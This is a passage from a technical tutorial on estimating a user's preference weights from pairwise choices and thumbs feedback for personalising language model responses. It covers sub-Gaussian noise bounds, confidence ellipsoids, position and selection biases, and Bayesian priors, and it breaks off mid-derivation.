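Suppose a system could show Ines the heat pump pair n times and count how often she picks A. The error in the observed share is the average of n noise terms. Applying the definition to each term in turn shows that this average is sub-Gaussian too, with R/√n in place of R. The tail bound then gives

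P(error ≥ ε) ≤ 2exp(−nε²/2R²),

and the right side is at most δ once

n ≥ 2R² log(2/δ)/ε².

Getting the error below 0.2 with 95% confidence (ε = 0.2, δ = 0.05) takes 47 answers when R = 1/2 and 185 when R = 1.

A thumb coded as −1 or 1 carries as much information as a choice coded as 0 or 1, despite the wider scale. An error of 0.2 on the thumb's scale is an error of 0.1 in probability, and a 0/1 choice needs the same 185 answers to get within 0.1. Two guarantees are easier to compare when ε is first expressed as a fraction of the scale.

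The number of answers needed, n, depends much more on the permitted error ε than on the risk of failure δ. Halving ε quadruples n, while cutting δ from 5% to 0.1% only raises n from 47 to 96.

Even 47 answers about a single pair don't guarantee that the estimate shows Ines prefers A. If her true probability is 0.69, an estimate within 0.2 of it could be as low as 0.49. The required number of answers is high partly because the guarantee holds for every possible probability. An ordinary normal approximation with Ines's actual variance gives 21 answers. A sensible system would ask about different pairs rather than repeat one question 47 times, and would use all the answers to estimate one vector. That requires a bound on the error in the whole vector.

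### The confidence ellipsoid

Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues provide such a bound for feedback whose average is linear in the features. To use it for choices, code the answer y as 1/2 if the user picks the first response and −1/2 if she picks the second, and assume that

P(first) = 1/2 + θ·z.

Novoseller and colleagues use this linear rule in their analysis and mention the logistic one as an alternative. Under the linear rule, θ is on a different scale than under Bradley–Terry. Ines prefers a response with one extra unit of detail 73% of the time and one with an extra unit of formality 38% of the time, so her linear weights are 0.23 and −0.12.

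After t comparisons, the system computes

V = λI + z₁z₁ᵀ + … + z_t z_tᵀ and θ̂ = V⁻¹(z₁y₁ + … + z_t y_t).

The matrix V records how much the system has asked about each direction. The estimate θ̂ is least squares with a penalty λ, which pulls it toward zero while there is little data. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true θ satisfies

‖θ̂ − θ‖_V ≤ R√(2 log(√(det V / det λI)/δ)) + √λ·S

after every answer, however long the process runs. The terms have these roles:

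- ‖θ̂ − θ‖_V is the square root of (θ̂ − θ)ᵀV(θ̂ − θ). It counts an error more heavily in directions the system has asked about often. The vectors that satisfy the inequality form an ellipsoid around θ̂, which is narrow in those directions and wide in the others.
- R is the scale of the noise. Doubling it doubles the first term.
- det V / det λI measures how much the system has asked in total, across all directions. It grows with t, but the bound contains only the square root of its logarithm.
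- δ is the probability that the true vector ever falls outside the ellipsoid.
- √λ·S covers the error from the penalty, where S is an upper limit on the length of θ that the developer has to supply. A larger λ raises this term and lowers the first one.

The bound has two terms because the error has two parts. Substituting y = θ·z + η into the formula for θ̂ gives

θ̂ − θ = V⁻¹N − λV⁻¹θ, with N = η₁z₁ + … + η_t z_t.

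The second part comes from the penalty, and its size is at most √λ·S. The first part comes from the noise, and this is where the sub-Gaussian condition does its work. Pick any direction ν and start with a stake of 1. After each answer, multiply the stake by

exp(η(ν·z)/R − (ν·z)²/2).

With s = (ν·z)/R, the definition says that this factor averages at most 1, whatever happened before. The stake therefore behaves like a gambler's money in a game that doesn't favour the gambler, and the chance that it ever reaches 1/δ is at most δ. With δ = 0.05, that means a twentyfold gain. Nobody knows in advance which direction the noise will push the estimate, so the proof averages the stakes over all directions, weighted by a normal distribution. The average works out as

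√(det λI / det V) · exp(‖N‖²/2R²), with ‖N‖ measured using V⁻¹,

and requiring it to stay below 1/δ gives the first term of the bound. Because V both measures the noise and comes from the same questions, statisticians call the result a self-normalised bound. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues took the averaging trick from work on random motion published in 1970. Researchers continue to rely on their theorem. *Improved Algorithms for Stochastic Linear Bandits Using Tail Bounds for Martingale Mixtures* (2023) restates it, and *Direction-Aware Offline-to-Online Learning in Linear Contextual Bandits* (2026) proves a version for a fixed number of rounds in the same way.

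This argument holds even when the questions depend on earlier answers. That matters because a system learning about Ines will choose its next pair based on what she has already picked. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues list three earlier papers whose proofs contain mistakes because they don't account for this dependence.

To illustrate the bound, suppose Ines has judged 80 pairs that differ by one unit of detail and 20 that differ by one unit of formality, with λ = 1, S = 1/2, R = 1/2 and δ = 0.05. Then V has 81 and 21 on its diagonal, and its determinant is 1,701. The first term of the bound is 1.83 and the second is 0.5, so the ellipsoid has a radius of 2.33. Dividing this radius by √81 and √21 gives the margins for the two weights. If her answers match her probabilities exactly, the estimates are 0.23 ± 0.26 for detail and −0.12 ± 0.51 for formality.

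After a hundred comparisons, the theorem can't rule out that Ines is indifferent to detail. If the developer had planned exactly 80 comparisons about detail and needed only that weight, the simpler formula would give a margin of 0.15. The ellipsoid is wider because it covers both weights at once, at every step, even when the system chooses its questions as it goes. With a hundred times as many answers in the same proportions, the radius grows only to 2.88, and the margin for detail falls to 0.03.

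This was a large improvement for its time. Under the same conditions, the 2008 bound that Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues use for comparison gives a radius of about 60 after those first hundred answers.

The number of features matters a great deal as well. A simpler form of the bound replaces the first term with

R√(d log((1 + tL²/λ)/δ)),

where L is the greatest length of any z. All else equal, going from two features to an embedding of 1,000 numbers makes this term 22 times as large.

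The ellipsoid alone doesn't limit regret when the user compares two responses. The usual proofs assume the system learns about the features of everything it shows. As Novoseller and colleagues point out, a comparison gives information only about the difference between two options, while both options add to regret.

### The hard part is the mean

For bounded feedback, Hoeffding's lemma guarantees the tail condition, but only if the noise has mean zero. Novoseller and colleagues say their labels are sub-Gaussian "provided that" the noise averages zero given the past, which follows from their assumption that the average label is linear in the features. A preprint of the 2011 paper, *Online Least Squares Estimation with Self-Normalized Processes*, lists two conditions separately, first that the average feedback is θ·x and then that the tails are light. The published version combines them, since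 the second implies the first. The separate list is more useful to anyone applying the theorem, because a developer can verify the tail condition from the feedback buttons on the screen, but the condition on the average is an assumption about how the user responds.

Suppose the system always puts the more detailed response first, and Ines picks the first response 10 percentage points more often than she would based on her tastes alone. She then picks the more detailed response 83% of the time instead of 73%. Measured against her true vector, the noise is still 0.27 or −0.73, so its width is still 1, but its average is now 0.10 instead of zero. The table shows the 95% intervals from the simple formula when the observed share is exactly 83%.

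| Comparisons | Interval | Includes the true 73%? |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 64% to 100% | Yes |
| 500 | 77% to 89% | No |
| 5,000 | 81% to 85% | No |

The estimated preference for detail is partly a preference for whichever response comes first. With little data, the interval is wide enough to obscure this bias, but it narrows around the biased estimate as data accumulates.

The system can easily turn this bias into noise by tossing a coin to decide the order. The detailed response then gets 83% of the votes when it comes first and 63% when it comes second, which averages to 73%. The system can also record the order as an extra feature and learn a weight for it. Both fixes require someone to anticipate the bias.

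A wrong formula does the same kind of damage even if the user has no biases. Imagine a user who follows the Bradley–Terry model exactly, with a weight of 1.0 on each worked example and 0.8 on each analogy. The system fits the linear rule instead. It has tested worked examples with pairs that differ by three of them, and analogies with pairs that differ by one. The user picks the response with more worked examples σ(3) = 95% of the time and the one with the extra analogy σ(0.8) = 69% of the time. A straight line divides the first effect by three:

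- 0.453/3 = 0.15 for each worked example
- 0.190/1 = 0.19 for each analogy

The two weights are now in the wrong order. If the system has to choose between adding one worked example and adding one analogy, it adds the analogy, although the user would prefer the worked example 55% of the time. After 5,000 comparisons of each type, the intervals are 0.144 to 0.157 and 0.171 to 0.209, which do not overlap. The noise stayed within an interval of width 1 throughout. The logistic curve flattens for large gaps and the straight line does not, so the fitted weights depend on which pairs the system showed. Fitting a logistic model would solve this problem, but the ellipsoid above is for least squares and would have to be modified.

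A pooled model has the same fault, since its errors about Paul are bounded but don't average zero.

We can bound the error that a wrong mean causes. If the model's average is off by at most ε on every answer, this can add as much as ε√t to the radius of the ellipsoid. Even in a direction that the system asks about every time, the radius is divided by only about √t, so an error of up to ε remains however much data arrives. In the example with the position bias, adding 0.10 to the margin after 5,000 comparisons gives an interval from 71% to 95%, which does include the true value. But a developer who knew ε would usually know enough about the bias to remove it. The size of such biases in practice has to be measured and can't be derived from the theorem.

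### Reading times and edit lengths

Tails matter when feedback has no upper limit. Suppose a system treats the time Ines spends on a response as a sign of interest. She usually takes 30 seconds, but once in a hundred responses she leaves the window open for an hour while she goes to lunch. That hour adds 36 seconds to her average and more than doubles it. Edit length has the same problem, because a user can't delete more words than the response contains but can paste in a whole chapter.

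Sub-Gaussian noise must have very light tails. If the probability of a reading time longer than u falls off like exp(−u), the average of exp(sη) is infinite for every s ≥ 1, so no value of R satisfies the definition. Exponential tails are still fairly light, and the times people leave a window open probably have heavier ones.

The simplest remedy is clipping, which means recording any time above a cap as the cap. With a cap of 120 seconds the noise has a width of 120, so R = 60, and 738 readings are enough to estimate the average clipped time to within 6 seconds. But the average clipped time can be lower than the average reading time. If Ines really does study one response in ten for 200 seconds, clipping lowers her average by 8 seconds, and the times it shortens are for the responses that interest her most. If those tend to be the detailed ones, her estimated weight on detail falls. A higher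 cap reduces this error but increases R, so the developer has to trade one against the other. Taking logarithms of the times involves a similar trade-off, because θ then predicts the average logarithm instead of the average time.

Robust estimators still estimate the original average and need only a finite variance. A simple one, the median of means, might split 240 independent readings into 24 groups of ten, average each group, and take the median of the 24 averages. The lunch hour spoils one group, which hardly moves the median. Each group's average is within 2/√10 = 0.63 standard deviations of the truth with probability at least 3/4. The median can be further off than that only if at least half of the groups are. Since each group is either off or not, we can treat it as a 0/1 choice and use Hoeffding's lemma to show that the probability of at least half being off is at most exp(−24/8),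 or 5%.

This protection makes the error bound looser. If the noise were sub-Gaussian with R equal to its standard deviation, the plain average of the same 240 readings would be within 0.18 standard deviations of the true value. For fitting a whole vector, a common robust method penalises large errors in proportion to their size instead of their square, so that one extreme reading can't dominate the fit. If the noise is lopsided, however, this method also shifts the target of the estimate somewhat.

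For most systems it is easier to avoid the problem by asking for a thumb or a choice.

### Tastes that vary within and between people

Researchers also apply the term "sub-Gaussian" to the preference vectors themselves, which is a separate assumption from the one about noise.

*Provably Efficient Multi-Objective Bandit Algorithms under Preference-Centric Customization* (Cao, Shi and Shroff, 2025) lets one user's preference vector vary from round to round. In its example, hotel guests rate the price, location and other aspects of a stay, then give an overall score. The overall score is a weighted sum of those ratings, with slightly different weights each time because they are drawn from a fixed distribution. The system tries to estimate the average weights, so the variation around them counts as noise.

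This noise grows with the features. Suppose Ines's weight on detail is 0.7 half the time and 1.3 the other half. Her reward then varies by 0.24 either way for a response with a detail of 0.8, but by only 0.06 for a response with a detail of 0.2. In a simulation by Cao and colleagues, 80 scores for an option with low aspect ratings gave more accurate estimates of the weights than 80 scores for an option with high ones. To correct for the uneven noise, they weight each observation by one over the squared length of its feature vector, so that a single R applies to all of them.

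A linear model can therefore handle inconsistent tastes, provided that the user's weights vary each time independently of the past. A mood that lasts all week violates this condition, because Monday's answers then predict Tuesday's errors. In the Bradley–Terry model, even independent variation makes preferences look weaker than their average. For example, if the reward gap between two responses is 0 on half the occasions and 2 on the other half, the user picks the better one 69% of the time, whereas a constant gap of 1 would give 73%.

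The other use of the assumption is to describe how people differ. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the optimal regret of collaborative personalized linear bandits*, write each user's vector as a population average μ plus a personal deviation. They first assume that the deviations follow a normal distribution, then extend the result to sub-Gaussian ones. A vector is sub-Gaussian if its component in every direction is. The extension is easy because their proof uses only how normal deviations average out and how quickly their tails fall. If the deviations have scale τ, their average over m users in any single direction exceeds s with probability at most exp(−ms²/2τ²). This is the one-sided version of the formula for averaging answers, with people in place of answers.

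Noise in Ines's answers is new each time, so it averages out as she gives more of them, but her deviation from the population is the same in every answer. Asking more people gives a better estimate of μ without bringing μ any closer to Ines's own preferences. In the algorithm of Huang and colleagues, users therefore pool their data only until the target error is about as small as the spread between them, and then each user learns alone. In a simulation with 100 users, pooling throughout did best at the start, but its regret kept growing at a constant rate because it settled on one best option for everybody.

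A sub-Gaussian population also need not cluster around its average. If 70% of users are like Ines, at (1.0, −0.5), and 30% are like Paul, at (−1.0, 0.5), then μ is (0.4, −0.2). Everyone's deviation lies within a bounded interval, so by Hoeffding's lemma the population is sub-Gaussian, with a scale of 1.12, yet nobody's vector is near μ. Being sub-Gaussian implies only that extreme tastes are rare, though a small τ would also mean that most users are close to the average.

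## Checking real feedback against the assumption

Feedback buttons guarantee that a user's errors have light tails, but the errors can still be large or have a nonzero average. Developers have to measure both the size and the average. The simplest way to measure the size is to ask people the same question twice.

### How often people repeat a choice

In the study behind *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten participants judged 75 pairs of responses again after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. Only one response in each pair drew on stored facts about the participant. Participants made the same choice for 51 pairs (68%). They repeated 34 of the 46 choices (73.9%) where they had first called one response "much better", and 17 of the 29 (58.6%) where they had called it "slightly better".

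Suppose a person picks the response she generally prefers with probability p, independently each time. Her two choices agree if she picks it both times or neither time:

agreement = p² + (1 − p)².

Agreement of 68% gives p = 0.8, so one choice in five goes against her tastes. Even a predictor that knew her tastes perfectly would therefore be right only 80% of the time. The same formula gives a maximum accuracy of 85% for the strong preferences and 71% for the slight ones.

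These ceilings are higher than the agreement rates because a repeat compares two noisy choices, whereas a prediction is compared with only one. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* describes its predictor's 72.8% accuracy on strong preferences as approaching the 73.9% agreement rate, which makes the predictor sound almost perfect. It is better to compare that accuracy with the 85% ceiling, which leaves a good deal of room for improvement.

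The true ceiling could be lower than 80%, since some pairs are harder than others. If participants had firm preferences on 36% of the pairs and chose at random on the rest, their repeat answers would still match 68% of the time, but the best possible predictor would also score only 68%. The ceiling could also be higher, because the scale included "about the same", and choosing it on the repeat counted as a mismatch. In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), 63% of the disagreements between human annotators were between a tie and a clear choice. If that share applied here, only 9 of the 24 mismatches would be reversals, and the ceiling for clear choices would be about 92%.

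The sample is also very small. If the 75 answers were independent, the 95% interval for agreement would be 57% to 77%, and the ceiling would be between 68% and 87%. The real uncertainty is greater because the answers came from only ten people. Chance alone would produce a gap as large as the one between strong and slight preferences about one time in six.

Larger studies exist, but none repeats quite the same test. Watts, Gumma and colleagues (2024), in *PARIKSHA*, repeated about 2,000 comparisons of answers in ten Indian languages with the two answers swapped, and the verdict stayed the same more than 90% of the time. However, each verdict was the majority vote of three annotators. Ignoring ties, a majority verdict would stay the same 90% of the time even if each annotator made the same choice only 76% of the time. Many of the pairs were probably easy too, since the thirty models ranged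 from GPT-4o to small ones that handled these languages badly.

For *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) brought back 530 people who had contributed to PRISM two years earlier. Each participant talked to four models side by side, then ranked them and rated them from 0 to 100. The top-ranked model also had the highest rating in 68.8% of trials. Assuming ties were rare, the rankings and ratings agreed on the order of about 79% of all pairs of models. Participants ranked and rated the models in one sitting, so changing tastes can't explain much of the mismatch.

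In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) searched the original PRISM data for pairs of nearly identical exchanges rated by the same person. In 136 of 683 such pairs, the ratings differed by at least 15 points out of 100. They report an average difference of 23.7 points, which is hard to reconcile with so few large gaps, so the true share of large gaps may be higher. One participant rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100.

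Ghafouri and colleagues call answers like these, from people who have no opinion, non-attitudes, and recommend excluding them or giving them less weight. For pairwise choices this seems mostly unnecessary. If Ines doesn't care which of two greetings she gets, θ·z is close to zero and the model already gives each greeting a probability of about one half. Her answer adds little information, but it doesn't bias the estimate. Non-attitudes do bias the estimate when people without an opinion follow the wording or the position of the responses, and Ghafouri and colleagues are right that a standard noise model can't distinguish these answers from real preferences.

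*On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024) has a better design for measuring how consistent people are. Its participants, 30 in one study and 82 in another, chose which of two patients should receive a kidney, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Some questions appeared in every session. A similar study could be done with language model responses.

### Errors that lean one way

**Order.** Kirk and colleagues placed their four models in random positions, so each position would have received about 25% of the first-place rankings if order had no effect. The last position received 28.6%, with odds 1.19 times those of the first position. If an effect of that size carried over to two responses, it would turn a 50% preference into 54%. That 4-point bias is smaller than the 10-point bias in the earlier example.

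The order of options can bias choices more when the list is longer. In August 2009, the question-and-answer network Stack Exchange stopped listing equally scored answers from oldest to newest and began shuffling them. *Quantifying the Impact of Cognitive Biases in Question-Answering Systems* (2019) used this change to show that users were up to 30% more likely to choose an older answer when it came first than when the order was random.

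Simulated users can be far more sensitive to order than people. When GPT-4o simulated Kirk and colleagues' participants and held its own conversations, it ranked the model in first position best in 44.9% of trials and the model in last position best in 7.2%. Simulated choices also vary between identical runs. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) found that two small OpenAI models gave a verdict other than their most common one 13.6% of the time.

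To measure a position bias, a system can show the same pair in both orders. Let g be the user's reward gap between the two responses and b the advantage of coming first. Then

P(picks the first position both times) / P(picks the second position both times) = e^(2b).

The gap g cancels out, so pairs of any difficulty can be counted together. If users pick the first position both times on 60 pairs and the second position both times on 40, the position bias b is ½ log 1.5 ≈ 0.2, which gives the first of two equally good responses 55% of the votes. Counting only how often the verdict changes would mix this bias with random inconsistency.

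**Voluntary votes.** Most users never click thumbs up or down, and those who do are often annoyed. In *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, Morandi and Viswanathan (2026) cite figures from their own earlier publication on a deployed system, where 34% of the votes were positive but the corrected estimate of satisfactory responses was 83%. A user satisfied with 83% of responses would cast 34% positive votes if she were 9.5 times as likely to vote when dissatisfied as when satisfied.

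The effect on a preference vector can be much milder. Let r₊ be the probability that a satisfied user clicks and r₋ the probability that a dissatisfied one does. Among the votes the system receives,

log-odds of a thumbs up = (θ·φ − expected reward) + log(r₊/r₋).

In the example, the last term is −log 9.5 = −2.25 for every response, so a free constant in the model can account for it without changing the estimated feature weights. The estimates become wrong when the user's clicking habits depend on the features. If Ines, when dissatisfied, is three times as likely to complain about a formal response as about a casual one, her estimated weight on formality falls by log 3 = 1.1, which is more than twice the size of her true weight of −0.5.

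Correcting the estimated satisfaction level requires outside information, because many combinations of satisfaction and click rates produce the same vote counts. In Morandi and Viswanathan's simulations, the plain average of the votes was off by 25 to 43 percentage points. Their statistical correction was off by 4 to 13 points when it started from a rough estimate of the click rates, and by 22 to 33 points without one. A developer could get better information by asking a random sample of users whether they were satisfied.

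Pairwise votes can be voluntary too. The French government's comparison website, which Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues (2026) describe in *compar:IA*, had collected over 600,000 prompts but only about 250,000 votes by February 2026. If users skip pairs only because the two responses are close, the estimate of θ stays unbiased, because whether they vote depends on the pair and not on which response they would have picked. But the pairs they do vote on are easier than average, so accuracy on those pairs overstates accuracy on all the pairs users see.

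**Silence.** Suppose the user who is satisfied 83% of the time clicks on 2% of the responses that satisfy her and 19% of those that don't. When she doesn't click, the probability that she is satisfied rises slightly, to 86%. A system that records silence as halfway between a thumbs up and a thumbs down would badly underrate those responses. But other users are silent because they have given up.

It is hard to replace asking users what they prefer with observing their behaviour. Kirk and colleagues recorded which model participants wrote to first and how much they wrote to each. These signals matched participants' stated favourite in only 30% to 39% of cases, compared with 25% for a random guess among four models.

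**Changing tastes.** In the earlier example, a reward gap that was 2 on half of the occasions and 0 on the rest looked like a steady 69% preference. If the gap is 2 when Ines studies and 0 when she works, her preference is actually 88% when studying and 50% when working, so 69% is wrong for both. Her errors average zero overall but not within either task, so the noise condition fails when the prompt reveals the task.

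Tastes may change more slowly over time. Kirk and colleagues showed participants the descriptions of an ideal AI that the participants had written two years earlier, and 92% agreed that the text still reflected their preferences. Over those two years, the share who used language models daily grew from 5% to 32%. The 92% figure may overstate how stable preferences are, because nearly half of the participants edited their text, though usually only a little, and people readily accept a statement presented as their own.

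In *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026), fifty people chose between two AI responses and then explained their choices. In 200 cases, the explanation page showed the response they had rejected as the one they had picked. Participants failed to notice 91% of these swaps, and some praised the response they had rejected. If a system shows Ines her inferred tastes and asks her to confirm them, she may therefore say yes even if they are wrong.

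**Misread messages.** If Ines's polite thanks come mostly after long explanations, a keyword classifier that counts them as approval will overestimate how much she likes detail. Automatic judges can also be wrong. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) reports that language models that used people's follow-up messages fixed 9% to 32% more cases than those that didn't, but automatic judges frequently preferred the versions that ignored the feedback. A developer who relied on such a judge might conclude that the messages were useless.

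Users can also pick up the style of what they read. In Kirk and colleagues' conversations, when a model's flattery and agreement rose by one point on a ten-point scale, the user's rose by 0.06 points in the next turn. This effect is small, but it could build up over months of use, so that the system would partly be learning tastes it had created.

A user who knows that votes affect later responses may exaggerate her preferences. If Ines mildly dislikes formality but votes against every formal response to be safe, her weight on formality will look like that of someone who can't stand it. Choices alone therefore can't show how common strategic voting is.

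### Weak tastes or erratic choices

To represent how consistently a user follows her tastes, we can add a factor β to the choice rule:

P(user picks A over B) = σ(β θ·z).

A user with θ = (2.0, −1.0) and β = 0.5 has the same choice probabilities as Ines, who has θ = (1.0, −0.5) and β = 1. No number of comparisons can tell them apart, because only the product βθ affects the choices. Someone with strong preferences who answers carelessly looks the same as someone with weaker preferences who answers more carefully. Repeating the pairs doesn't help, because the agreement rate also depends only on βθ.

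Puech and colleagues assume one known β for all users. Suppose two users both have the vector (1.0, −0.5), but one is careful, with β = 2, and the other is erratic, with β = 0.5. A model that sets β to 1 for both estimates (2.0, −1.0) for the careful user and (0.5, −0.25) for the erratic one. With enough data, it predicts both users' choices correctly and ranks their responses in the right order, but it makes the careful user's preferences look four times as strong as the erratic user's.

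This error matters when a system weighs reward against something else. If it adds the two users' rewards to choose one response for both, the careful user gets four times the influence. If it tailors a response only when the gain in reward justifies a longer wait, it tailors fewer responses for the erratic user, although she wants tailoring just as much. Predictions can also be worse when data is scarce, because a prior based on typical consistency makes the model overconfident about erratic users.

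To separate taste from consistency, the system needs a unit that means the same for both users, such as a second of waiting. It could vary how long each response takes and learn a weight on waiting time. Dividing the weight on detail by the weight on waiting cancels β and gives the number of extra seconds the user would wait for one more unit of detail. Money can also be the unit. Kirk and colleagues' participants bid $0.43 more per week for a model tuned to their own ratings than for the untuned one, although the payments were hypothetical.

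A fitted vector can also be short because the features miss what the user cares about. Repeated pairs help detect this. If Ines makes the same choice on 90% of repeated pairs but the model predicts barely more than half of her choices, her tastes are consistent and the feature list is missing something, such as jokes.

Accuracy is a poor check on the vector's length. Wu trained reward models on data with a growing share of the labels flipped at random. Flipping 10% of them lowered the smaller model's accuracy by only 0.9 points. Its reward margin, the average gap between the chosen and the rejected response, halved when 16% were flipped, and the larger model's halved at 33%. Accuracy can change little while the margin shrinks because flipping 16% of a user's choices turns a 95% preference into 81%, which cuts the gap estimated with the Bradley–Terry formula from 3 to about 1.4 but leaves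 the same response preferred.

### A practical checklist

Repeating pairs is the most informative check, but each repeat takes the place of a new question. Measuring an agreement rate of 68% to within 10 percentage points takes about 84 repeated pairs, more than most users will tolerate. A developer can instead repeat a few pairs per user and pool the results to estimate typical consistency. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) models a similar check, in which paid annotators label the same pair twice. This check detects carelessness but not bias, since an annotator who always picks the longer response will pass.

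The developer can check calibration using only choices kept out of the fit. If strong predictions are wrong too often, the vector may be too long, or the user may sometimes click at random. Very unequal pairs help distinguish these explanations. A user who clicks at random one time in ten picks the better response at most 95% of the time, however large the gap. Shortening the vector, by contrast, still allows predictions close to 100% when the gap is large enough.

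To check whether a user's tastes have changed, we can fit one vector to her odd-numbered choices and another to her even-numbered ones, and compare their predictions on the same pairs. We then do the same with her earlier and later choices. If the early and late vectors differ clearly more than the odd and even ones, her tastes have probably changed. Both halves must come from the same person, because random halves of many people's pooled choices can give similar results even when each person is erratic. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), such pooled halves gave almost the same result, with a reliability of about 0.97.

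| Check | Warning sign | Change to the model |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat some pairs days later | The user often reverses her choice | Expect lower accuracy, and ask about pairs that differ more |
| Compare repeats with predictions | She is consistent, but predictions are poor | Add features |
| Show pairs in both orders | She picks one position twice more often than the other | Randomise the order and add a weight for position |
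| Check predicted probabilities | Choices predicted at 90% come true 75% of the time | Penalise long vectors more, or add a rate of random clicks |
| Check them separately for each task | They are right overall but wrong within tasks | Multiply features by task |
| Fit halves of one user's history | Early and late halves differ more than odd and even ones | Give old choices less weight, or add a short-term vector |
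| Ask a random sample of users for a verdict | They are more satisfied than the volunteers | Add a constant to the thumbs model, and model who clicks if that depends on the features |
| Compare answers about key terms with choices | She asks for "formal" but picks casual responses | Define the term with examples, or fit stated tastes separately |

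## Estimating one user's vector and choosing the next question

When the features are fixed, the user's vector is the only unknown, and a small logistic regression can estimate it from pairwise choices. But people answer few questions. Trials with real users have relied on 5 to 20 comparisons per user, so the starting assumption about the vector and the choice of questions matter about as much as the regression itself.

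### The penalised fit

Let yᵢ be 1 if the user picked the first response in comparison i and 0 if she picked the second. The estimate θ̂ is the vector that maximises

Σᵢ [yᵢ log σ(θ·zᵢ) + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − σ(θ·zᵢ))] − (λ/2)‖θ‖².

The sum is the log-probability of the user's choices, and the last term penalises long vectors. Without the penalty, no vector fits a single choice best. If Ines picks A over B, doubling any vector that favours A makes her choice more probable, so the weights grow without limit.

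The penalty is equivalent to a prior under which, before any feedback, each of a new user's weights independently follows a normal distribution with mean zero and variance 1/λ. The prior density of θ is then proportional to exp(−λ‖θ‖²/2). By Bayes' rule, the posterior density is proportional to the prior density times the probability of the observed choices. The logarithm of the posterior density is the objective above plus a constant, so θ̂ is the posterior mode, the most probable vector given the answers.

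The objective has only one maximum. Its matrix of second derivatives is −H(θ), where

H(θ) = λI + Σᵢ σ′(θ·zᵢ) zᵢzᵢᵀ

and σ′, the slope of the logistic function, equals p(1 − p) for a choice with probability p. The sum is never negative in any direction and λI is positive in all of them, so the objective curves downward everywhere. Any standard method therefore finds the same answer.

At the maximum the first derivatives are zero, which gives

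λθ̂ = Σᵢ (yᵢ − σ(θ̂·zᵢ)) zᵢ.

Each answer moves the estimate along its own z, and moves it further when the fitted vector gives that answer a lower probability. For the heat pump pair, z = (0.6, −0.4) and z·z = 0.52. With a standard normal prior (λ = 1) and one choice of A, the estimate is c·z with c = 1 − σ(0.52c). This gives c = 0.44, so θ̂ is about (0.27, −0.18). The predicted chance that Ines picks A rises from 50% to 56%, still well below the true 69%. A much wider prior lets one answer move the estimate too far. If each weight has a prior standard deviation of 5, the same choice gives θ̂ = (2.1, −1.4) and a predicted chance of 86%.

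With a prior centred on zero, swapping the winner and loser in every comparison turns θ̂ into −θ̂, so every prediction reverses. The predictions of a language model given the user's past choices in its prompt may not reverse. In *Using Context Is Not Enough*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) swapped the labels in the histories given to reward models of this kind, and 86% of the predictions that had been correct stayed the same. The models did use the histories, which raised training accuracy from 48% to 97% in one test, but they seem to have relied more on the topics of the past conversations than on which responses the user chose. Wang and colleagues propose adding a multiple of the difference between the chosen and rejected responses' internal features to some of the model's weights. This update is close to the first step of fitting a logistic regression that starts from zero.

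### A better starting point than zero

A prior centred on zero treats the typical user as indifferent to everything. If earlier users' vectors have mean μ and covariance matrix Γ, the system can instead use the penalty

½(θ − μ)ᵀΓ⁻¹(θ − μ).

If 70% of users are like Ines and 30% like Paul, μ is (0.4, −0.2). We keep Γ = I for simplicity. If Ines picks A, her estimate is (0.62, −0.35), much closer to her true vector of (1.0, −0.5) than with the prior centred on zero. If Paul picks B, his estimate is (0.09, 0.01), whereas the prior centred on zero would have given (−0.27, 0.18). His true vector is (−1.0, 0.5), so the new prior makes his estimate worse, and users in the minority need to answer more questions before their estimates move away from the majority's tastes.

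The covariance lets an answer about one feature inform the estimate of another. Suppose the weights on detail and formality each have mean zero and variance 1, and their correlation is −0.5, so people who like detail tend to dislike formality. If a user picks the more detailed of two equally formal responses, the estimated weight on detail rises to 0.40 and the estimated weight on formality falls to −0.20.

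A normal prior is a poor fit for a population that falls into distinct groups. *Adaptive Querying with AI Persona Priors* (2026) replaces it with a finite list of personas and uses a language model to supply the probability that each persona would give each answer. After the user answers, the system multiplies each persona's weight by the probability that the persona would have given that answer. If the personas are Ines and Paul, with weights of 70% and 30%, one choice of B changes the weights to 51% and 49%. This method needs no data from earlier users, but its estimate will be poor for a person unlike any of the personas.

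*Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (Bose, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents CAPE, which uses earlier users' complete profiles to learn a prior over which preferences go together. It then asks a new user about five of 15 criteria, such as humour or formal definitions, and uses the answers so far to choose the next question. In one task, which was to explain why someone might walk to work instead of driving, CAPE next asked about formal definitions if the user had strongly rejected a conversational tone, and about humour if the user wanted one.

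The researchers scored responses on a scale where 0 is an untailored response and 100 is one written with full knowledge of the user's profile. Averaged over medical, mathematical, commonsense and social questions, CAPE scored 81. Using the average preferences of earlier users, without asking anything, scored 76, so CAPE's five questions added about five points. Without the learned correlations, asking the questions was barely better than using the average preferences. The simulated users cared about only two to four criteria each, so most direct questions would have revealed no preference. They also answered consistently, unlike real users.

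### What the answers have settled

The matrix H also describes the remaining uncertainty. The posterior is roughly normal near its peak, with covariance H⁻¹, so H measures precision, the inverse of variance.

After Ines's one choice, p is 0.557 and p(1 − p) is 0.247, so the precision along z has risen from 1 to 1 + 0.247 × 0.52 = 1.13. The precision is still 1 along (0.4, 0.6), which is perpendicular to z. The next pair should therefore differ in that direction, with one response both more detailed and more formal than the other. Ines would pick that response 52% of the time and Mei 69%, so the answer helps distinguish Ines from Mei.

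Ines judged 80 pairs that differ by one unit of detail and 20 that differ by one unit of formality. If her answers match her true probabilities, the fit gives 0.94 ± 0.47 for detail and −0.41 ± 0.81 for formality, where the margins are 95% ranges from H⁻¹. Both estimates are closer to zero than her true weights because of the prior. The margins are reliable only if the prior and the choice rule are roughly right.

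Faury, Abeille and colleagues (2020), in *Improved Optimistic Algorithms for Logistic Bandits*, prove a guarantee that needs no prior, the logistic counterpart of the confidence ellipsoid. Write g(θ) = Σᵢ σ(θ·zᵢ)zᵢ + λθ. Since the first derivatives vanish at θ̂,

g(θ̂) − g(θ) = Σᵢ ηᵢzᵢ − λθ

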